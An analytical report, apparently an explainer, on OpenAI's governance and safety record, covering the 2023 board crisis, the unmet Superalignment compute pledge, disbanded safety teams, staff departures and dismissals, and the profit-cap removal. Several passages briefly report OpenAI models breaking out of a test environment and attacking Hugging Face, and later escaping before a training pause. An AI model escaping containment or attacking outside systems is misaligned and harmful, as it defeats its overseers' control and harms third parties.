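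This criticism is largely right, but a more careful process also had risks. Consulting Microsoft or interviewing more executives would have given Altman time to organize against the directors, and he proved very good at that. McCauley heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". With advance warning, Altman could also have tried to change the board. Toner had published the CSET brief on costly signals that October, and Sutskever, who remembered it as praising Anthropic, found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at one point supported the idea. Secrecy made the dismissal possible, but it also contributed to its failure because the people whose support the directors needed heard about it only afterwards.

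OpenAI says the quarrel was about trust. If so, it may be weak evidence about safety commitments. The board was not trying to stop a release or enforce a clause of the Charter, and the staff who signed the letter were not voting against safety. Some of them might have backed the directors if they had seen proof that Altman had misled the board about a dangerous model.

However, dismissal was also the main sanction behind OpenAI's other promises. The board could not keep Altman out after dismissing him over honesty, and it would have faced the same pressure from staff, the investor and the share sale if it had dismissed him for breaking the Charter. It could have taken a smaller step, such as delaying one product, which might have met much less resistance. But it would have needed accurate information about the product, and the directors could not count on getting that if they could not trust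 the chief executive's reports.

All three explanations therefore seem partly true. The departure of staff and capital was a real threat, the directors made it worse by preparing badly, and the breakdown of trust mattered for safety because the board relied on Altman to tell it what the company was doing. It is uncertain whether a well-prepared board would have won, but it would have had a better chance if Murati and a few other senior people had publicly supported it on the first day.

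### What a board would need

A board can use its power only if it has its own sources of information. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and about the India test from an employee who mentioned it in passing, and their case against Altman came largely from one executive, relayed by another. They needed to get the results of safety reviews directly from the reviewers, and they needed a way to investigate complaints without going through the chief executive. In March 2024 the new board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission. Such a hotline might have alerted the directors to the India test sooner. But a hotline is useful only if the people who receive the reports understand them, and Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

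The board also needs a successor who has agreed to take the job, knows the reasons for the change and will defend it in public. Murati knew the company well and had provided some of the evidence against Altman. But she wanted him to stay, and her signature on the letter probably did more damage to the board than any other. Shear had no such history with Altman, but he had no following among the staff. When Altman returned, Shear said he was "deeply pleased" and that this route had "maximized safety".

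Support among the staff is harder to arrange, because a board cannot easily campaign against its own chief executive before it dismisses him. It can talk to employees regularly, so that they don't first hear from the directors in a crisis, and give them reasons they can check. It can also try to make sure that employees' savings don't depend on one person staying in charge. The directors had done little of this by November 2023, and they lost the support of even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and co-led the Superalignment team.

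## Did OpenAI's safety teams get what they were promised?

In July 2023, before the board crisis, OpenAI made an unusually specific public promise to give Sutskever's Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power, or compute, the company had secured by then. People who knew the team's work say that it got far less. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording allows several readings. The most lenient reading gives the company until July 2027 to deliver.

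### The wording of the pledge

The team had four years to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a human and then run it on a vast scale, so they needed a lot of compute as well as good researchers.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. At the top, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as working out how to align superintelligence. Neither version makes clear how much compute OpenAI would provide, when, or to whom.

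"Secured to date" most naturally refers to compute that OpenAI already owned or had under contract in July 2023. But the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a shorthand that also left out the date.

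The timing was just as vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so some of the compute could go to other teams.

### What a fifth was worth

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge then comes to 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly over four years. Suppose also that OpenAI uses 100 units in the first year and triples its use every year after that.

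| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | 5 units as a share of the total | A fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 units | 5% | 20 units |
| Second | 300 units | 1.7% | 60 units |
| Third | 900 units | 0.6% | 180 units |
| Fourth | 2,700 units | 0.2% | 540 units |

OpenAI would use 4,000 units over the four years. The literal pledge comes to 20 units, or 0.5% of that, while a fifth of the total would be 800 units, 40 times as much.

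Waiting also lets OpenAI keep the pledge with a smaller share of its compute. If it gave 1 unit a year for three years and the other 17 in the fourth, that last contribution would take about 0.6% of its compute for the year. Providing all 20 units at the start would have taken a fifth of the compute it had then. The researchers would get the same total either way, but if OpenAI waited, most of it would come too late to be much use to a team with a four-year deadline.

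All this makes a breach hard to prove. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months, the team should have received a little over 4 units if the pledge meant 5 units a year, about 17 if it meant a fifth of everything, and only 1 on the delayed schedule. OpenAI also did not disclose in the announcement how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not have calculated 20% of it.

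### What the team received

Kahn's sources, about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, said that its compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and never came close to 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

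Five of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the pledge in July and lost interest after falling out with Sutskever, as the five sources' account suggests, or the pledge may never have had much effect on the budget. On either account, the team depended on one executive's influence, which a firm commitment would have made unnecessary.

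According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of OpenAI's chips, the team's share of its computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work.

Whether the figure shows a breach depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 1% or 2% of the 100 units in the example, the team got less than half of what an even schedule required. If OpenAI's total had already grown to 300 units a year, the same percentage would be 3 to 6 units, which is roughly on schedule. Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, but on an even four-year schedule it wouldn't have received that much by May 2024 anyway.

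Kahn's report also warrants caution because his sources were anonymous and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. His sources were close to a team that had lost an internal fight, and researchers at an AI company nearly always want more chips than they get. Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams. But his sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

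Some of the evidence also comes from named sources. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Neither man gave a percentage, but it seems very likely that the team got much less than its members expected and that OpenAI's leaders turned down requests that the pledge would easily have covered.

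### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. They also asked what it was doing to meet the commitment or, if it did not plan to, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. He added that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, not one team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much compute safety work had received so far.

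Kwon had a point about the team, because the announcement expected others to contribute. But it promised the compute for controlling superintelligence, not for safety work in general, and it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's later reading lets it count that existing work towards the 20%.

This change matters because a company has to do much of that work anyway. A chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice is hard to sell and likely to attract lawsuits, so OpenAI would spend compute on preventing this even without a promise. If such work takes 20 units over four years, OpenAI can keep the broader promise without reallocating any compute. Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date", so it sounded larger than the original pledge even though it was easier to keep.

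OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for work on controlling superintelligence. Without those figures, even the senators could not check the pledge. The researchers on the team could see their own budget but could not make the company increase it.

### What happened to the four teams

Superalignment was one of four OpenAI teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI has disbanded three of them and reorganized the fourth several times.

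| Team | Task | Period | Size | What happened to its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Both leaders resigned; the rest moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Study the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Until late 2024 | Not reported | They could apply for other jobs at OpenAI; some left |
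| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | They moved to other teams; the leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks before release | Since 2023 | Not reported | OpenAI says the team still exists, without its former head |

Some of the Superalignment researchers left their new jobs. Fortune (2024) names eight safety researchers who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, a co-founder.

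The best account of AGI Readiness comes from Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness in May 2026. She said that the team worried particularly about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work elsewhere. Campbell looked for another role but found none that would let her continue what she had been doing, so she left, as Piedmont Exedra reported. She thought it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work. (The same report dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024 as well, but OpenAI had disbanded that team in May.)

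Campbell also said that people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" over time, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Asked about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, she said the model itself had not posed a great danger. She objected because she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful.

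Her concessions under cross-examination make her more believable. She agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and AIChief reported that she rated OpenAI's approach to safety above that of Musk's company, xAI. But her testimony is stronger evidence of OpenAI's changing priorities than of a broken promise, because OpenAI does not appear to have publicly promised the AGI Readiness team a share of compute or said how long it would keep the team.

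Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. OpenAI had disbanded it by February 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the members had new roles. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, left the company in summer 2026. The team had seven people and a broad brief to promote the mission, so it probably could never have delayed a product.

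The Preparedness team matters more for releases, because its tests help determine whether a model needs extra safeguards. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. The company called this a "bigger role", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the job looked much less prominent than his old one. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to return to hands-on technical work, and OpenAI said it had spread preparedness work across several teams. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the new head of Preparedness.

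Scandinaro held the post for about six months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its earlier story and described Scandinaro's exit from the role as the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated hers on 18 August.

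In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The work therefore continues, and it may be too strong to call the team disbanded. But OpenAI no longer has an executive whose whole job is to judge catastrophic risk across all of these areas, because Jain also oversees the rest of the company's safety work.

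### Do safety researchers have more influence inside other teams?

OpenAI's leaders say that spreading safety staff through the company makes them more effective. In July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president whose job now covers both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change. Chen said in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026).

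This argument is serious because a safety researcher who joins a project at the start can change how a model is trained, while one who first sees the finished model can do little except ask for a delay. Separate teams can also become isolated. When Superalignment closed, several safety experts told The Information that keeping it apart from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them dynamic". The team's history supports their view, since it could not get the chips it wanted despite having its own name, famous leaders and a public pledge.

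Chen's memo to staff gave another, less reassuring reason for the merger. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, according to WIRED, and said that release cycles had become much shorter. Closer integration may help safety researchers keep up with that pace, but it does not give them extra time, which they may need more than integration.

Merging the teams can leave a company's leaders unaware of safety problems. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that would take three weeks to fix, in a model due for release in one week. If she works for a separate safety division, its head can take the problem to the chief executive, who must choose between two senior people and will probably leave some record of the choice. If her manager is also responsible for the launch, that manager can decide whether to delay it without consulting anyone else. The manager may well decide correctly,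 but the chief executive and the board may never learn about the decision. OpenAI's directors had this problem in 2023, when they depended on executives to tell them about safety reviews.

The usefulness of either arrangement depends on whether safety staff can delay a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, they can only advise the chief executive or a delegate, so a separate team would have no more formal power than an embedded one. A separate team's advantage would be a senior person with a clear duty to object, and OpenAI has been losing such people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, Heidecke and Achiam among the summer's departures. Agarwal had earlier chaired the internal group that advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

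Having a dedicated head does not guarantee that OpenAI will follow its safety framework either. OpenAI appointed Scandinaro in the same month that it released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics believed the framework required, though he may have arrived too late to affect that release. OpenAI's leaders paused training in August 2026, a month after the merger, which shows that they can still act on safety under the new structure. But they did so only after a model had escaped, so the pause is weak evidence that an embedded researcher could have persuaded them to stop beforehand.

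The merger's effect on compute is also mixed. Glaese oversees research as well as safety, so she may be better able to get chips for a safety project than Superalignment was after it lost Sutskever. But she may also have to choose between that project and making the next model more capable. The merger makes OpenAI's 20% pledge even harder to check, because the same training run can make a model both safer and more useful, and someone has to decide how much of it counts as safety. OpenAI could keep most safety researchers inside other teams and still give a small separate group its own compute, a published budget and direct access to the board. That would preserve most of the benefits Chen describes, and the group could at least show when the company had cut its share.

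## What do the departures of safety staff show?

Many of the people who led or worked on OpenAI's safety teams have left the company. Some said they left because it was neglecting safety, while others gave different reasons or praised the company when they left. The departures are good evidence that several safety researchers lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, but weaker evidence that those leaders broke any particular promise. Resigning seldom seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct, though speaking out afterwards sometimes did.

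### Who left, and what they said

The table lists some of the best-known departures, all from OpenAI except the last.

| Who | Role | When | Stated reason | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | Vice president of research, and other senior staff | From December 2020 | To pursue their own vision of safe AI | Founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | OpenAI was not ready for AGI | Independent forecasting |
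| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Disagreement over OpenAI's priorities | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | August 2024 | Hands-on alignment research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish | Independent policy work |
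| Lilian Weng | Safety lead | November 2024 | Wanted to try something new | Thinking Machines |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could escape human control | Not reported |

Leike was the most direct, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever, who had resigned a few days earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

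Schulman denied that he was leaving OpenAI for lack of support, and wrote that its leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. He joined Anthropic, then left after about six months for Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati had founded. Counting his departure from OpenAI as a protest would be a mistake.

The founders of Anthropic are harder to classify. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, describes them as an earlier wave of departing OpenAI safety staff. Amodei has denied the common story that they left over the Microsoft deal, and has said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. That is a disagreement about how to build AI safely, but many founders of start-ups also leave their employers because they disagree with the company's vision.

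Brundage and Kokotajlo separately complained about limits on publishing research. Brundage cited them as one reason for leaving. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Two firsthand accounts of the same restriction are better evidence than one person's general unease. But OpenAI does not appear to have promised its researchers that they could publish whatever they liked.

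### How many safety researchers left in 2024?

The most quoted figure comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. About 14 people, or 47%, had therefore left, mostly over the previous several months. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout.

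Kokotajlo left in April, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the later departures. But Goldman names ten other people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. If all of them were among the original 30, they and Kokotajlo account for 11 of the 14. The figure of 30 is less certain, because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo did not include other staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products.

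Whether 14 departures out of 30 is a lot depends on how many people would have left anyway. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months. If safety researchers were just as likely to leave, and each decided independently, the chance of 14 or more departures would be about 1 in 26,000. If 40% of the others left, the chance would be more than 1 in 4. But the decisions were not independent, since OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May and some people probably left because their leaders had.

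The most useful comparison would be with the departure rate of OpenAI researchers of similar seniority who did not work on safety. The second would be with the rate for safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic over the same period, because demand for their skills was rising everywhere and Anthropic was hiring from OpenAI. Nobody appears to have published either rate. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore shows that OpenAI lost much of its expertise on long-term risk, but not that safety staff left at an unusual rate.

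### What a resignation proves

A researcher may resign in protest, for better pay, because of exhaustion, or because a project has ended, and these reasons overlap. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the members had to find new work inside the company or elsewhere, and someone who chose Anthropic may have been both protesting and taking the better job.

A resignation is more convincing as a protest when the person gives something up by leaving. Kokotajlo risked losing most of his wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said. Someone who criticizes a former employer after joining its competitor gives weaker evidence of sincerity, though the criticism may be just as accurate.

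Sincere people can also be wrong about what their company is doing. One former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". An employee in that position can reasonably lose trust in the company without being able to show that it broke a commitment. Leike's complaint about computing power is stronger evidence because he led the team and knew how much it had received.

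The public also hears much less from people who stay. Kokotajlo said that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Some of the 16 who remained may have thought OpenAI was careful enough. Others may have agreed with the critics but hoped to do more good from inside, or needed the money. Since current employees can lose their jobs for speaking to reporters, their silence is poor evidence of either view.

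### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also gave departing employees an agreement in which they promised never to disparage the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Vox published the terms that month.

The pressure to sign came from equity. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit units, which vested, or became earned, over time. OpenAI warned departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose even vested units if they did not sign. It could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees turned units into cash. Because the units had no open market, exclusion alone could have made them almost useless for years.

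Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times valued his units at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, and he was prepared to lose them all. An employee with a similar stake who signed and then criticized OpenAI would have risked a similar sum. This resembles the enforceable bet in Schelling's example of the house buyer, because breaking the promise carried a large and definite penalty. OpenAI's leaders faced no comparable penalty if they broke a safety promise.

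The day after Vox's first report, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take back equity. His signature makes his account harder to believe but does not disprove it, because chief executives sign many legal documents without studying each clause.

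Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released people from the old ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had taken the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the regulator. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

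These agreements make it harder to interpret what departing staff said before late May 2024. Sutskever may have been sincere in his farewell, but he wrote it when the standard exit papers still forbade criticism. Other people may have left in protest and said nothing.

### Letters and a court brief

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on the "right to warn" about AI. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked them not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms and had an internal hotline, so it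 could agree to part of the letter without changing much. Giving employees a way to reach outsiders was the harder request, because complaints could then be judged by people the company does not control.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Their lawyer was the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, and the group included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Rosie Campbell.

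One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration calling the Charter a "smoke screen" that helped OpenAI to recruit and keep idealistic staff but put "no real check" on its growth. He also accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is a reason for caution, but he told Fortune that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his charges, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

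The largest protest came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. This is rare evidence about people who stayed, and it suggests that concern inside OpenAI went far beyond the few dozen who had resigned. But the signatories asked the government to act, so their employers could agree without giving anything up.

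### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

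An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. After the three published their own account on 8 October, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed. It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also praised the three researchers' work and their willingness to challenge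 ideas.

The three researchers describe the same events differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and his colleagues maintain that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

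Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

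Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They also said OpenAI had never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo.

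Both accounts agree that Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material outside the company, and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They disagree about whether OpenAI had allowed this conduct. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers say people were working under norms that changed afterwards. OpenAI has not published the policies or the specific violations. It may have good reasons, such as employees' privacy, but outsiders cannot judge the dispute without them. The researchers could answer only the allegations they had heard.

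OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule selectively. Suppose five employees each sent an outside partner a document without approval, and the company dismissed only the two who had criticized a launch. Both would have broken the rule, but they would have lost their jobs because of their criticism. To judge whether rule-breaking or criticism better explains what happened at OpenAI, an independent investigator would need the written policies and a record of how the company treated other people who broke them.

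Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may have discouraged other staff from speaking openly with outside evaluators. Safety staff who work with these evaluators decide every day how much to tell them, and if they do not know where the limit is, saying less is safest for their careers. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would also help the company if its main concern is confidentiality.

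### When leaving or speaking changed a decision

The clearest success was the end of the non-disparagement terms. OpenAI reversed its policy within days, after a former employee refused to sign and a journalist obtained the documents. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the terms. It said it had never used them to take anyone's equity, and keeping them would have damaged recruitment. The reversal let more people criticize OpenAI, but it did not delay a model or give a safety team more computing power.

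The 2025 court brief may have helped preserve the nonprofit's control. Less than a month after Lessig filed it, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end that control. But OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power over the company than 12 former employees did.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had the largest audience. About 100 million people saw his posts. He had worked on pretraining, not safety, and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, and New York City's council invited him to testify.

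Three days after the first reports of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. The timing suggests that Coxon added to the pressure on them. But the Hugging Face incident and the July letter had come first, and Amodei may already have been planning his essay.

OpenAI partly kept Altman's promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, so the dismissals did not end its work with METR, although the three researchers had feared they would. OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalizing such contracts, so there is little reason to credit the researchers' letter for the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had much less access than an employee. OpenAI gives them some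 of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment.

Most individual resignations had no such visible result. OpenAI closed Leike's and Brundage's teams after the two men left. In late May 2024 it announced a safety committee whose members included Altman, other directors and five senior employees. By April 2025, three of those five, Schulman, Weng and Aleksander Mądry, had left OpenAI or moved to other work, the newsletter Obsolete reported. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI could replace these people, but their successors would need time to gain the same standing.

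Staff who leave a company can still influence it. After Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI followed their new company in publishing a safety framework and promising access for evaluators. But their departure also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and so another reason to hurry.

Numbers and timing seem to matter more than the strength of the complaint. In November 2023 more than 700 employees threatened to leave together unless the board reversed its decision, and it did. The 14 or so safety researchers who left in 2024 went one at a time, mostly without making a demand first. They would have made up less than 2% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023, and once they had left, the company had nothing to gain by giving them what they wanted.

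Outside assessors can do some of an internal critic's work, and OpenAI cannot dismiss them as it dismissed Korbak. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations OpenAI chose in November, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. But Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for only four months. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

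## How was the profit cap removed, and what did the nonprofit get?

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to remove its profit cap, and it did so through an exchange of shares on 28 October 2025. The plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but OpenAI dropped that part after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap and received stock worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will get more from this stock than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but probably much less if OpenAI makes the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

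### A plan to end both safeguards

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Hays (2024) wrote in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role.

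OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The structure was meant to prevent the board from doing so, since investors in 2019 had to agree that the Charter came first.

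Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that the corporation would be too free to become a "normal company" if it had a well-funded nonprofit alongside it.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. He added that a capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies.

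This second reason is weaker than it looks. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach their caps, so keeping the caps costs them little. If OpenAI pulls far ahead of its competitors, the original case for a cap applies again. Competition does make it harder to raise money with a cap, because an investor who dislikes it can buy shares in Anthropic or xAI instead. Both of Altman's reasons therefore amount to saying that OpenAI had to offer investors terms as good as its rivals'.

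Some investors had already made their funding conditional on a restructuring. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reported that a funding round in autumn 2024 required OpenAI to restructure within two years, and that a later round led by SoftBank required it to do so by the end of 2025. SoftBank approved $22.5 billion of its investment a few days before the restructuring was completed, on the condition that OpenAI complete it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

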